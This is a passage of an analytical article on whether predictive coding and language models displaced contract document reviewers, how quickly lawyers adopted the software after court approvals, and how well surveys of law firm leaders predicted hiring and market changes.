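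Other reviewers work directly for law firms, or for outsourcing companies that the Bureau may classify outside the staffing industry. The employer survey covers a single pay period, so it captures permanent jobs better than two-month projects. In the household survey, a reviewer between projects may count as unemployed.

### Ten experts or a hundred contract reviewers

Bennett Borden, a lawyer who helped lead e-discovery work at the Virginia firm Williams Mullen, gave the most specific estimate for this group. In ABA Journal's *Still Searching*, Borden said that with predictive coding "you can do more with 10 expert reviewers than 100 contract attorneys." Borden was describing experience and gave no date, but also expected the software to mean "fewer people." If that ratio held across the whole market, the same amount of work would require at least 90 percent fewer reviewers.

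Borden's main example was a fraud investigation in which the software found a document that mentioned a meeting and a code word for its subject, then looked for others linking that word to the people who attended. Maura Grossman told the same magazine that a team could reduce more than 300,000 documents to the 3,500 that mattered in a single weekend. At 50 documents an hour, a lawyer would need 6,000 hours to read all 300,000 and 70 hours to read the 3,500.

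These examples involve finding the most important documents, but a response to a discovery request has to include most of the relevant ones, even those that matter little. In Henig's project, for example, search terms had already narrowed the collection, and Henig marked 10,103 of the 12,938 documents, or 78 percent, as responsive. Software that made the same decisions in advance would have reduced the reading by only 22 percent if the firm still wanted someone like Henig to read every responsive document.

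The saving could have been much larger if the firm had reorganized the work. A second team reviewed the documents that Henig and the other first-level reviewers had marked as responsive, and a third checked the privileged ones. Quinn Emanuel could have had software select the documents for those teams, which would have eliminated Henig's job. The software could save a fifth of the first reading or all of it, depending on how much the firm trusted it.

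People in the industry and corporate lawyers in charge of discovery told Remus and Levy that predictive coding had replaced contract lawyers in some parts of document classification. But they said the volume of discovery had grown enough to keep contract lawyers' employment level across the market as a whole.

Borden and the interviewees could both have been right if few cases used the software. Suppose it removes 90 percent of the reading wherever lawyers use it, and let *a* be the share of documents in those cases. To keep total review hours constant, the number of documents must grow by a factor of

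1 / (1 − 0.9*a*).

If 10 percent of cases use the software, 10 percent more documents are enough to keep total review hours the same. If half of cases use it, the number of documents must grow by 82 percent, and if every case does, it must grow tenfold.

Remus and Levy report no figures for the growth in volume or the number of reviewers, and the claim appears only in a footnote. Their interviewees were employers and buyers, who may know that they can always find enough reviewers without knowing how many are looking for work. Above the Law's account of desperate reviewers in 2014 does not contradict the interviewees. If jobs moved from New York to Dayton, reviewers in New York would have struggled even if the national total had stayed the same.

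### Prices for people and language models

More recent evidence comes from regular surveys in which ComplexDiscovery and EDRM, an industry group that develops e-discovery standards, ask people in the business what document review costs. ComplexDiscovery's *The Pricing Pulse* (2026) covers the winter 2026 survey, which had 53 respondents, down from 70 in summer 2025. The table shows how many people named each price per document for review by a human lawyer, calculated from the published percentages.

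| Survey and place of work | Under $0.50 | $0.50 to $1.00 | Over $1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025, onsite | 3 | 15 | 17 |
| Winter 2026, onsite | 2 | 16 | 12 |
| Summer 2025, remote | 4 | 24 | 12 |
| Winter 2026, remote | 7 | 15 | 10 |

The typical price for remote review was between 50 cents and $1 per document in both surveys. More respondents named a price below 50 cents in the winter survey, but the change from 4 in 40 to 7 in 32 could easily be due to chance. About a third of respondents in each survey didn't know the price.

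Hourly prices show no decline either. Of those who gave an hourly price for remote review, 37 percent put it above $40 in summer 2025 and 44 percent in winter 2026. For onsite review, the share stayed at just under 60 percent. The hourly and per-document prices are consistent, since a reviewer who costs $35 an hour and reads 50 documents an hour costs 70 cents a document.

Human review has nevertheless become cheaper in real terms. Henig's wages alone came to 80 cents a document in 2012, or about $1.10 in early 2026 prices. Of the 32 people in the winter survey who named a price for remote review, 22 put it at $1 or less, including the agency's share. Reviewers may be reading faster, earning less or getting easier documents.

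Language models are much cheaper still. In another installment of ComplexDiscovery's *The Pricing Pulse*, 34 respondents gave a per-document price for review by a language model. Nineteen said between 11 and 50 cents, eleven said less and four said more. The median answer was between 11 and 25 cents, about a quarter of the typical price for review by a person.

Clients who use a model may still have to pay people to review some of the documents. Ten of the 53 respondents reported that when a model can't process a document, a person reviews it at the standard rate. Lawyers may also want to read what the model selects. Suppose a model sorts a million documents at 18 cents each, and people then read 200,000 of them at 75 cents each. The bill comes to $330,000, compared with $750,000 if people read all million. The client saves 56 percent, while human reading time falls by 80 percent.

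Clients have a strong reason to switch, but these surveys don't measure how many have. ComplexDiscovery's 2025 article suggested that language models might reduce demand for routine review in the longer term, but that is a forecast. Stable hourly prices are only weak evidence that demand hasn't fallen. RAND thought in 2012 that reviewers' pay had fallen about as low as it could go. If agencies can't find lawyers for less, a fall in demand will mean fewer and shorter projects at the same hourly rate.

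A survey of 163 lawyers and hiring managers by Paragon Legal had more optimistic results. ABA Journal's *AI may be a boon for contract attorneys, new study shows* reports that 66 percent of legal departments expected to use more contract lawyers over the following year. Among the lawyers, 72 percent had not had to accept lower pay because of AI, so up to 28 percent may have had to. Paragon supplies contract lawyers to corporate legal departments, so it has a commercial interest in demand for them. It expected the highest pay in employment law, marketing, technology deals and general commercial work, so the results apply mainly to lawyers who do more than read documents for lawsuits.

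### Evidence of displacement and how to get more

Software had very probably taken over some of contract reviewers' work by 2016, since even the people who told Remus and Levy that employment was level agreed that software had replaced lawyers in part of the work. The number of reviewers is unlikely to have fallen by 90 percent by then, because law firm clients and review companies would have noticed. A fall of perhaps 10 or 20 percent could have gone unnoticed. Reviewers' pay and working conditions did get worse in some cities, but outsourcing and a surplus of lawyers are enough to explain that.

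The years since language models arrived are harder to judge. Software that costs a quarter as much as a human reviewer gives clients a better reason to replace reviewers than they had in 2011, when the alternative to an expensive associate was often a cheap contract lawyer. But the price difference doesn't measure how many projects agencies have lost, and growth in the number of documents could again offset part of the loss.

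Staffing agencies' payroll records could show how employment of hourly reviewers changed. The records would need to cover the same agencies from about 2005 to the present and include the hours reviewers worked on each project, because otherwise an increase in short assignments could look like an increase in employment. Revenue would be a poor substitute, because an agency that starts selling software can earn more while employing fewer people. The Bureau of Labor Statistics could help by publishing the missing annual figures for lawyers at staffing agencies, but these would still exclude reviewers employed directly by law firms or by outsourcing companies.

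Researchers could not separate the effects of software, outsourcing and a decline in lawsuits using payroll records alone. They would need data from review platforms, the databases in which reviewers open and mark documents. Henig worked on one called Relativity. The data could show how many documents each case contained, how many a person opened and whether software had ranked or classified them first. Researchers could then compare similar cases with and without the software, and follow the same clients over time to see whether they collected more documents once review became cheaper. If human hours per case fell but total hours did not, Remus and Levy's interviewees would be right about the period after 2023 as well.

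## The forecast that courts and clients would make the software standard

The job forecasts could come true only if lawyers used the software. In October 2011 Andrew Peck, a federal magistrate judge in New York, wrote in a legal magazine that many lawyers and clients seemed to be waiting for a judge to approve the software. Four months later, in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe et al* (Peck, 2012), he gave what appears to have been the first such approval.

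Ralph Losey, who had represented the advertising group Publicis in that case, expected predictive coding to catch on in 2013. New England Biz Law Update's *After breakthrough year, predictive coding catching on* (2013) quotes his "hope and prayer" that it would replace keyword search within three years, or by March 2016. In the same article, an employee of the software maker Recommind expected clients to push for the change because it would save them money.

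In late 2012 a consultant interviewed 30 in-house lawyers at large American companies for FTI Technology's *Advice from Counsel*. Predictive coding would be a key e-discovery tactic in 2015, according to 57 percent of them, and 43 percent named the courts as a cause of future change. FTI sold e-discovery services, so it had an interest in the forecast. Hampton (2014) wrote in *Predictive Coding* that the software was "poised to become a standard practice" in the near future. Hampton worked at Skadden, the firm for which David Lola had reviewed documents by the hour.

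Nobody defined "standard," but a fair test is whether lawyers used the software in most cases with electronic documents by early 2016. A more lenient test would count only very large cases.

### What the judges decided

Peck's 2012 ruling approved the software but did not order anyone to use it, and he added a footnote to correct some blogs that had reported otherwise. Both sides had accepted it for a collection of about three million documents and disagreed only about how to use it. The defendant, a Publicis subsidiary, wanted to review and hand over just the 40,000 highest-ranked documents, at an estimated $5 each. Peck refused to set a cutoff before anyone knew how many relevant documents it would leave out. He also wrote that his approval did not mean lawyers had to use the software in every case.

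Lawyers still wondered what would happen if one side objected to the software, according to The Legal Intelligencer's *Predicting the Future of Predictive Coding*. In April 2012 a Virginia judge allowed a defendant to use it over the other side's objection. That October a Delaware judge told both sides in another case to use it, though neither had asked to. He later let the plaintiff opt out because it had too few documents for the software to save much money.

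In March 2015, Peck wrote in *Rio Tinto PLC v. Vale, S.A. et al* that it had become "black letter law," or settled law, that courts would let a party use the software to review its own documents. But judges had refused to force it on a party that didn't want it. They also disagreed about whether a party had to show its opponent the documents it had used to train the software.

England's first ruling on the software came in February 2016, in *Pyrrho Investments Ltd v MWB Property Ltd* (Matthews, 2016). The companies in the case had 3.1 million documents to search. Matthews, the judge, expected a full manual review to cost at least several million pounds. Estimates for the software ranged from £181,988 to £469,049, or 6 to 15 pence a document, plus monthly hosting fees and the cost of any further manual review. The parties had already agreed to use the software, and Matthews approved its use.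 He recalled that software companies had demonstrated primitive versions to skeptical lawyers, himself included, in the mid-1980s.

McGregor (2016), in *Use of predictive coding for e-disclosure endorsed by English High Court*, predicted that the ruling would probably be a turning point in England, because American courts had settled the question less than three years after Peck's first approval. But that approval did not oblige anyone to use the software, as Peck showed in August 2016 in *Hyles v. City of New York et al* (Peck, 2016). A woman suing the city for discrimination asked him to make it use the software instead of keywords. Peck agreed that the software was generally cheaper and better, and said he would have liked the city to use it, but he refused to compel it because the party handing over documents may choose any reasonable method. He wrote that a time might come when the software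 was so common that declining it would be unreasonable, but "we are not there yet."

The forecasters were therefore right about the courts and too optimistic about lawyers. Losey's three-year forecast period had ended five months before the Hyles ruling, which *The Top Twenty-Two Most Interesting e-Discovery Opinions of 2016* (Losey, 2017) ranked first. Keyword search remained in use much longer. eDiscovery Today's *2026 State of the Industry Report Is Out* (2026) pointed out that even AI companies were using search terms to respond to discovery requests.

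### How often lawyers used it

Reliable counts are scarce, and they measure different things. The figures below come from RAND; a count of court opinions by the e-discovery company Kroll Ontrack, in ABA Journal's *Law by the Numb#rs*; a practitioner's blog, eDiscovery News Source (*Predictive Coding Part III*, 2014); and *Humans Against the Machines* (Keeling, Chhatwal and colleagues, 2020).

| Year | Group | Measure | Result |
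|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Eight very large companies | Used predictive coding for review | None |
| 2012 | Court opinions on e-discovery | Discussed the technology | 9% |
| 2014 | Audience at an industry event | Had ever used it on a live project | About 60% |
| 2014 | Companies, by the blogger's estimate | Share of cases in which they used it | 7–10% |
| 2020 | Keeling and three co-authors | Share of their own matters | Almost all |

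The two figures for 2014 are compatible because most people in the audience who had used the software had done so only once or twice. If 100 firms each handle 12 cases a year, and 60 of them try the software in one case each, 60 percent of firms have used it but only 5 percent of cases have involved it. The blogger's estimate of one case in 10 or 15 is also rough, but it is clearly too low to meet the test of use in most cases. It covers companies that had considered the software and usually decided against it, so lack of awareness does not explain the low use.

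The effect on jobs depends more on the share of documents reviewed with the software than on the share of cases that use it. Suppose lawyers use the software in one case out of ten, and that case has ten times as many documents as each of the others. It then contains 10 of every 19 documents, or 53 percent. Nobody has published the real proportion, but lawyers had the most reason to use the software in their largest cases, so the share of documents was probably well above 10 percent in 2014.

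Firms that "used" the software also did very different things with it. A firm that leaves the low-ranked documents unread saves most of the reading. A firm that only ranks the documents, so that reviewers see those most likely to be relevant first, may still have people read all of them. Hampton suggested a review in which a law firm's own lawyers read the highest-scoring documents and contract reviewers read the rest. That saves no reading, and it could shift hours from associates to contract reviewers. According to eDiscovery News Source, it was common in 2014 to rank documents without removing any, and other users removed only some.

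Use probably rose a lot in the following years, at least in large cases. Engstrom and Gelbach (2020), in *Legal Tech, Civil Procedure, and the Future of Adversarialism*, described predictive coding tools as "quickly becoming a fixture of complex litigation practice." Keeling and colleagues wrote that many firms already used them for large reviews. These are specialists' impressions, and Keeling's co-authors include two consultants who advise clients on such tools. The lenient version of the forecast may have come true by 2020, about five years later than FTI's interviewees expected. In England, lawyers still used the software relatively infrequently when Matthews approved it.

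### Why lawyers were slow to use it

Use of the software was still low two years after the 2012 ruling, so other obstacles must have mattered more than the lack of a ruling.

The cost of training the software was one of them. The plan in Da Silva Moore called for senior lawyers to code at least 12,298 documents: two random samples of 2,399 each, 4,000 found with the plaintiffs' search terms, and at least 500 in each of seven rounds of training. At 50 documents an hour and $463 an hour, the average rate at large and midsize firms in 2016, the coding would take 246 hours and cost about $114,000.

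Contract reviewers were the cheaper choice in many cases. William Henig's reviewing cost 80 cents a document in wages, so $114,000 would have paid people like him to read about 142,000 documents. At the $8.50 a document that Verizon paid, it would have covered only 13,400. By this rough calculation, cheap labor raised the minimum size of a case worth automating about tenfold, though Verizon's price probably covered more than a first reading. Practitioners reported similar minimums. The Boston lawyer Jonathan Sablone told New England Biz Law Update that the software became more efficient at 100,000 documents or more, and eDiscovery News Source put the minimum at around 50,000.

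Training costs explain slow adoption better in the early years than in the later ones, because continuous training, which Cormack and Grossman tested in 2014 and 2015, needs no separate set of training documents. The software also became cheaper. Flaherty notes in *Job-killing legal technologies*, written no later than 2018, that Thomson Reuters had included predictive coding in the free part of its e-discovery product. But one of the blogger's clients, who had received the software as part of an existing license, still hesitated to use it on live cases because the vendor would not or could not explain how the software made its decisions.

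Disputes between the parties were a further deterrent. According to Gordon Rees' *Predictive Coding*, the lawyers in Peck's first case were still filing long briefs nearly a year after his ruling. Peck warned in 2015 that if courts held the software to a higher standard than keywords or manual review, parties would avoid it for fear of spending more on arguments than they saved on reading. The next year, for example, New York City refused to use the software because of the cost and because it did not expect to agree with its opponent on the training documents.

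It is hard to tell how many other parties were put off in this way, because courts issue no ruling when a party quietly chooses keywords. The blogger thought that most parties did not find the software worth fighting over, and that some used it without telling their opponents. But legal uncertainty lasted until at least 2019, when Christian wrote in *Predictive Coding* that it was still unresolved whether a party could keep its training documents private.

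The fear of handing over privileged documents limits how much labor the software saves, but it is a weak reason for not using the software at all. Hampton wrote that predictive coding was not particularly reliable at recognizing privilege, and McGregor worried that the parties in Pyrrho planned little human review of what the software selected. A cautious lawyer can deal with this risk by having people read only the selected documents before they leave the firm. Keeling and colleagues did roughly that, insisting on a final human review but using the software in almost all their cases. Some companies whose survival depended on a case were an exception and wanted a person to read every document.

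Hourly billing may have slowed some law firms' use of the software, because shorter reviews bring in less revenue, but it can't be the whole explanation. Of FTI's 30 in-house lawyers, 27 chose their companies' e-discovery tools and vendors themselves, and Hampton wrote that some lawyers who wanted to use predictive coding met resistance from their own clients. New York City planned to have salaried staff read the documents, so nobody there stood to lose billable hours, but it still chose keywords. Salaries may even have discouraged the city from using the software, because a shorter review would not have lowered its payroll, while some vendors charged extra for predictive coding.

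Simpler tools also reduced the need for the software. Duplicate removal cut the Pyrrho collection from 17.6 million files to 3.1 million before any predictive coding began. The same proportional cut would shrink a collection of 300,000 files to about 53,000, near the minimum at which predictive coding was worth the trouble. But the Pyrrho files came from backup tapes, which tend to hold many copies of the same message. Verizon's collection shrank by only 30 percent. Email threading saves more time by grouping the messages in a conversation so that reviewers can read them together. These tools probably kept some midsize cases below that minimum, but they don't explain why lawyers would avoid predictive coding in a case that still had millions of documents.

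The evidence best supports the view that small cases and cheap reviewers together discouraged use of the software. Disputes were a further deterrent in cases large enough to justify it.

### How far low use explains the missing job losses

Low use matters very little to the forecasts about lawyers in general. Document review took 4.1 percent of the hours that the largest firms billed. If software saves 80 percent of review time and lawyers use it on a tenth of the work, total hours fall by

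0.041 × 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.003,

or 0.3 percent. If they used it on all of the work, hours would still fall by only 3.3 percent. The main reason that lawyers' jobs didn't disappear is that most of them spent little time on document review.

If the software cuts review time by the same 80 percent on each document, contract reviewers' hours fall by 8 percent when lawyers use it on a tenth of the documents and by 80 percent when they use it on all of them. Growth in the number of documents could easily have made up for the 8 percent loss.

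The blog eDiscovery News Source gave a similar explanation for why contract reviewers still had jobs. In 2012 the blogger had predicted trouble for them, but two years later wrote, "I must now admit I was wrong." The blogger's reasons were that lawyers didn't use the software in every case, that many used it only to rank documents or remove some of them, and that the amount of data had grown faster than expected. One client that did use predictive coding was reviewing at least as much data per employee as before.

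But low use may explain less than the share of cases suggests. If the largest cases contained 53 percent of all documents, as in the example above, and lawyers left the low-ranked ones unread, reviewers' hours would have fallen by 42 percent. The number of documents would then have had to grow by 73 percent to keep all the reviewers employed. Keeling and colleagues believed some jobs had been lost by 2020. They quote the Posse List, a job site for contract lawyers, which wrote that the need for large numbers of reviewers had "dwindled" as the technology improved. The site had more than 14,000 contract lawyers looking for work in about 2014, so it was well placed to notice a decline, but it gave no count of the jobs lost.

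### Whether lawyers are adopting language models faster

Nextpoint (2026), an e-discovery company, reports that 66.2 percent of respondents in eDiscovery Today's latest survey, which began in December 2025, said they used language models for document review in actual cases. Only 2.9 percent used them for none of the purposes listed. Language models had been widely available for about three years when the survey began.

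That is only slightly above the 60 percent of the 2014 audience who had tried predictive coding. Both groups were interested enough in e-discovery to attend an event or answer a survey. Both figures also count people rather than cases, so a lawyer who has tried a language model in one case counts as much as one who uses it in all of them. The higher figure therefore doesn't show that language models have replaced more human reading than predictive coding had by 2014.

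Other answers suggest that the new technology is spreading faster. Half of the respondents used language models to find privileged or personal information, a task at which predictive coding had been unreliable. More than 30 percent selected all seven uses in the survey, from translation to preparing for witness interviews, which people who had only experimented would be unlikely to do. ComplexDiscovery's *The Shift from AI Pilots to Production* (2025) also concluded from a separate industry survey that the technology had moved from trials into everyday work.

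Language models also avoid some of the obstacles that slowed predictive coding. A lawyer can give a model written instructions instead of coding thousands of examples, so the model can pay for itself in smaller cases. Someone still has to check the results, but checking one random sample of 2,399 documents would take about a fifth of the coding effort in the Da Silva Moore plan. The models are much cheaper than contract reviewers, whereas predictive coding often cost extra.

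Disputes about accuracy are likely to continue. In the 2025 survey, fear of errors was still holding back adoption, and ComplexDiscovery's *From deployment to discipline* (2026) found that the industry's concerns had moved from the price of AI to proof that it works. Peck's reasoning in Rio Tinto and Hyles would also apply to language models, because it did not depend on the type of software. A party could choose a model to search its own documents but could not make its opponent use one, and it might have to repeat the search if the other side showed that the results were deficient.

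In eDiscovery Today's *eDiscovery 2026* (2026), 37.4 percent of survey respondents expected language models to have a transformative effect on e-discovery during 2026. Like the forecasts for 2015, this newer one has a date but no measure of success. The most useful measure of the models' effect on jobs would be the share of documents that a model rejected and no person then read.

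## How well surveys of lawyers have predicted and described change

Much of the recent evidence on AI in legal work comes from surveys of lawyers, law firm leaders or e-discovery staff about what they do, expect or believe. Most of their forecasts are too recent to check. One exception is from Altman Weil, a consulting firm for the legal profession, which asked law firm leaders in 2011 and again in 2015 whether a computer like IBM's Watson could replace their lawyers and paralegals within ten years. Watson had beaten two former champions of the quiz show Jeopardy in February 2011.

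### The Watson question

The later survey went to the managing partners and chairs of 797 American law firms with 50 or more lawyers. According to Altman Weil's *Law Firms in Transition 2015* (2015), 320 of them, or 40 percent, completed it in March and April of that year. The survey ended with a bonus question about Watson. Slaw's *Law Firms [Slowly] in Transition* (2015), a column on a Canadian legal website, reports that the survey asked leaders whether they could "envision a law-focused 'Watson' replacing any of the following timekeepers" in their own firms "in the next 5 to 10 years." Timekeepers are the people whose hours a firm bills to clients. Leaders could select as many answers as they liked.

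The 2011 question about Watson was almost the same. Altman Weil's *2011 Law Firms in Transition* (2011) received replies from 240 of 805 firms (30 percent), though the published percentages imply that only about 200 answered this question.

| Answer | 2011 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Paralegals | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| First-year associates | 23.0% | 35.0% |
| Second- and third-year associates | 14.0% | 19.2% |
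| Fourth- to sixth-year associates | 5.5% | 6.4% |
| Service partners | 8.5% | 13.5% |
| Yes, but not in 5 to 10 years | 4.5% | 38.0% |
| Computers will never replace human practitioners | 46.0% | 20.3% |

The share of leaders who could envision a computer replacing first-year associates rose by 12 percentage points. The share answering "never" fell by 26 points and the share answering "not in 5 to 10 years" rose by 34, so the main shift was from ruling replacement out to expecting it later.

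Slaw inferred that more than half of the people who had answered "never" in 2011 had changed their minds. The survey can't show that, because Altman Weil did not track the same firms over time. At least 80 of the 320 firms that took part in 2015 had not done so in 2011.

Some leaders also gave answers that are hard to reconcile. In 2015 the shares of leaders who chose paralegals, "not in 5 to 10 years" and "never" add up to 105 percent, so at least one leader in 20 chose paralegals and one of the other two. They might have meant that paralegals would be replaced soon and partners later, but the questionnaire had no way to record that.

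Results for the largest firms rest on very few answers. In 2011, half of the responding firms with more than 1,000 lawyers (three of six) could envision Watson replacing their first-year associates, compared with 15 percent of firms with 50 to 99 lawyers.

Altman Weil's 2015 survey had not asked anyone what they expected, but the press made the result sound more like a forecast. That October, ABA Journal's *Will newbie associates be replaced by Watson?* reported that a growing number of leaders "believe" a computer could replace new associates. The American Lawyer's headline, which Stanford Law School's *More Robots v Lawyers* reproduces, was "Computer vs. Lawyer? Many Firm Leaders Expect Computers to Win." Bill Voge, who chaired the large firm Latham & Watkins, did predict that "we will always have first year associates."

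### Hiring at large firms after 2015

The ten years ended in spring 2025. The best record of what happened to first-year associates comes from NALP, an association of legal career professionals that tracks the first jobs of American law graduates. Its data cover the employment status of about 97 percent of graduates in the classes of 2015 and 2024. NALP recorded the class of 2024's jobs as of March 17, 2025, almost exactly ten years after Altman Weil's survey began.

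The figures for 2008 to 2015 come from Leipold and Collins (2016), and those for 2024 from NALP's *Class of 2024 National Summary Report*. The table covers firms with more than 50 lawyers, which is nearly the same group Altman Weil surveyed.

| Lawyers in the firm | Class of 2008 | Class of 2011 | Class of 2015 | Class of 2024 | Change, 2015–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51–100 | 1,026 | 888 | 811 | 1,332 | +64% |
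| 101–250 | 1,579 | 1,010 | 961 | 1,411 | +47% |
| 251–500 | 1,691 | 891 | 1,069 | 1,381 | +29% |
| More than 500 | 5,193 | 2,856 | 4,007 | 7,126 | +78% |
| Total | 9,489 | 5,645 | 6,848 | 11,250 | +64% |

The four groups of large firms hired 54 percent more graduates from the class of 2025 than from the class of 2015, by the counts in NALP's *Class of 2025 National Summary Report*. The graduating class shrank slightly over the same period, and these firms' share of all graduates rose from 17 to 29 percent. The class of 2025 took fewer jobs at firms with more than 500 lawyers than the class before it, which *Employment for the Class of 2025* (Gray and Taylor, 2026) calls the first decrease since the class of 2014.

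Mergers can inflate the figure for the largest firms, because two 300-lawyer firms that combine move into the top group. Gray and Taylor (2025) warn in *Employment for the Class of 2024* that mergers can change a firm's NALP category from year to year. But a merger among firms with more than 50 lawyers doesn't affect the total, and all four groups grew. The counts also include a few graduates who worked as law clerks or paralegals. Of the class of 2024's jobs at law firms of all sizes, 94 percent were for associates or other entry-level attorneys.

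Assume that every leader who could envision a computer replacing first-year associates was right about their own firm, and that all other firms kept hiring at the 2015 level. If the 320 firms were typical, the number of jobs would have fallen by 35 percent, to about 4,450. To reach the actual 11,250, the other firms would have had to hire two and a half times as many graduates as before. That is very unlikely, so computers probably replaced first-year associates at few of these leaders' firms by 2025.

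The leaders who answered in 2011 were no more accurate. The ten years their prediction covered ended in 2021, and by then hiring by the largest firms had risen with every class since 2014. Even more of the leaders had expected that a computer could replace paralegals, but the number of paralegals also rose in every official count.

Hiring figures can't show whether firms would have hired even more graduates without the software, or whether a computer could have done a first-year associate's work. Language models were available for more than two of the ten years, and a leader who had only imagined such a computer in 2015 could fairly claim to have been right about the technology.

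### Why the 35 percent is not a probability

A person can envision an event and still think it unlikely. Suppose that, of 100 leaders, the 35 who could envision the replacement of first-year associates each gave it a 30 percent chance, and the other 65 gave it a 2 percent chance. The average probability would be

(0.35 × 0.30) + (0.65 × 0.02) = 0.118,

or about 12 percent. If the 35 leaders were nearly certain, the average would be close to 35 percent. Altman Weil would have published the same result in both cases.

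The word "replacing" was equally vague, since it could mean replacing one associate or the whole first-year class. A Slaw columnist made a related criticism, that the question suggested a machine taking over from expert practitioners. The columnist thought it would have been better to ask whether technology would displace a significant part of skilled lawyers' work. A leader could answer yes to that and still plan to hire more associates.

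Most leaders did not select first-year associates or paralegals in either year. If treated as forecasts, the majority's answers were right. The press reported the minority's view because it was more surprising and was becoming more common.

### Changes that law firm leaders called permanent

Altman Weil also asked leaders every year which changes in the legal market were temporary and which were permanent. These answers are easier to score, because one lasting reversal refutes a claim that a change is permanent. *2016 Law Firms in Transition* (Seeger and Clay, 2016) received replies from 356 firms, a 45 percent response rate. The table compares five of its results with what happened later. The figures on rates, collections and billable hours come from Thomson Reuters, which collects them from large and midsize firms.

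| Change | Leaders who called it permanent in 2016 | Later record |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer support staff | 88.2% | The number of legal secretaries fell |
| Smaller yearly increases in billing rates | 65.6% | Increases grew from 2.9% in 2016 to 7.3% in 2025 |
| Smaller first-year classes | 62.8% | Large firms hired 64% more graduates in 2024 than in 2015 |
| Collecting a smaller share of fees | 62.5% | The share was 90.3% in 2025, still below the 94.6% of 2007 |
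| Erosion of demand for law firms | 61.9% | Billable hours grew by at least 1.9% in 2025 |

The majority was right about support staff and fee collection and wrong about the other three. Leaders may have predicted the change in support staff better because it was already well under way in their own offices and did not depend on the economy.

In 2009, in the middle of the recession, only 11 percent of leaders thought that smaller first-year classes would be permanent. The share rose to 40 percent in 2011, when hiring was near its lowest, and to 62 percent in 2013. Hiring had been recovering for two years by then, but it was still well below its 2008 level. Leaders seem to have given up on a recovery because it was slow, and in 2016 most still thought that smaller classes would be permanent.

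Law firm leaders changed their opinions after the market changed. Altman Weil's *2019 Law Firms in Transition* (2019) found that the share of leaders who expected demand to keep eroding had fallen by 7 percentage points in a year, and the share who expected smaller rate increases had fallen by 5 points.

James Leipold, then NALP's executive director, made the same mistake with far better data, including job records for nearly every graduate. In Collins and Leipold (2016), *Employment for the Class of 2015*, he expected technology and new competitors to put "downward pressure" on the number of lawyers in firms for years and perhaps decades. He also saw little reason for confidence that the entry-level market would return to what it had been before the recession. Those doubts proved too pessimistic. In 2024 law firms of all sizes hired 20,810 graduates, more than in the previous record year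 of 2007. The prediction of downward pressure is hard to refute, since other forces can outweigh it.

*Leadership and How to Squander It* (2015), a post on the blog Adam Smith, Esq., defended the Altman Weil surveys by arguing that asking the same questions every year cancels out flaws in the wording and the sample. That holds only if the flaws stay the same. The response rate rose from 30 percent in 2011 to 45 percent in 2016, and the firms that joined may have differed from those already taking part. Even if the flaws did stay the same, that would not make the forecasts accurate, because leaders who extrapolate from the last few years will give consistent answers that can all be wrong.

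### Who pays for surveys and who answers them

Altman Weil sells advice to law firms on how to adapt, so it had an interest in portraying change as urgent. Seeger and Clay wrote that a firm with no plan to meet its new competitors "ignores them at its peril." Most current surveys of AI in legal work also come from companies that sell to lawyers.

| Survey | Who ran it | Who answered |
|---|---|---|
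| E-discovery prices, winter 2026 | ComplexDiscovery, a trade publication, with EDRM | 53 people, including 23 from law firms and 13 from software or service providers |
| AI in legal work, 2026 | Relativity, which sells e-discovery software, with the research company IDC | 700 lawyers, paralegals and technology staff in 20 countries |
| Future of Professionals, 2025 | Thomson Reuters, which sells AI research software | About 2,300 professionals in law, tax and other fields |
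| Contract lawyers and AI | Paragon Legal, which supplies contract lawyers | 163 lawyers and hiring managers |

A survey's sponsor chooses the questions, and its customers and contacts are often the easiest people to reach, though their answers can still be true. Paragon reported that 86 percent of legal departments would be willing to pay more for contract lawyers who combine a specialty with skill in using AI, typically 11 to 20 percent more. Asking what the departments had paid their last contract lawyer would have given firmer evidence, because they could say they would pay more without committing to it. ABA Journal had to update its article on the survey when Paragon sent new information.

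ComplexDiscovery's *A Complete Analysis of the Winter 2026 eDiscovery Pricing Survey* (2026) makes the most modest claims of the four surveys, describing the answers as perceptions of prevailing prices, not records of transactions. ComplexDiscovery distributed the form through its own professional community and partners, and 49 of the 53 respondents worked mainly in the United States. The respondents were not a random sample, and even a random sample of 53 would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points for an answer that half of them gave.

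Respondents to the survey could also say that they did not know a price, and the share who did varied with how often people in the business see that price.

| Question in the pricing survey | Did not know, or said it did not apply |
|---|---|
| Hourly price of project management | 6% |
| Hourly price of remote review by a lawyer | 17% |
| Price per document of remote review by a lawyer | 30% |
| Price per document of review by a language model | 36% |
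| How the contract treats documents that a model can't process | 40% |
| How providers structure prices that depend on results | 79% |

Nearly everyone could name an hourly rate for project managers, because most vendors' proposals include one. Far fewer people could give a price for new kinds of service, and their answers are less reliable. When a survey requires everyone to choose an answer, the results don't show which questions respondents knew less about. Altman Weil's Watson question had no "don't know" option, although nobody in 2015 could have known much about computers in 2025.

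Two titles about Relativity's survey emphasized different answers. The journalist Jacqueline So (2026), in *AI has boosted recruitment in legal professions worldwide*, reported that 24.2 percent of respondents said AI had increased hiring at their organizations and 9.2 percent said it had reduced it. But 57.9 percent said it had made no difference. The title of Relativity's own press release gave this majority view, that AI had not yet changed hiring.

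The balance between reported increases and decreases is a poor measure of how many jobs were gained or lost, because each respondent counts equally. If ten small firms each hire one more lawyer and one large firm cuts 200 positions, ten of the eleven respondents will report an increase despite a net loss of 190 jobs. Respondents also have to judge whether AI caused the change. A paralegal or a technology manager may know that the firm hired more people but not whether it would have hired them without AI.

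In the same survey, 82.8 percent said that AI had helped their organizations cut costs. Both results could be true if the savings came from vendors, outside lawyers or overtime. Alternatively, respondents may be crediting AI with savings that nobody has measured.

Thomson Reuters asks professionals to forecast how much time AI will save them. In 2024 they expected it to save four hours a week within a year and twelve within five years. In 2025 the forecast for the following year was five hours a week, which doesn't show that anyone had saved the first four. Checking the 2024 forecast would have required asking the same people a year later how much time they had saved, and preferably measuring it as well. Five hours is an eighth of a 40-hour week, and large firms' billable hours rose instead of falling by anything like that. But clients may have bought more work, so the billing data don't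 refute the forecast.

### Time saved, as reported and as measured

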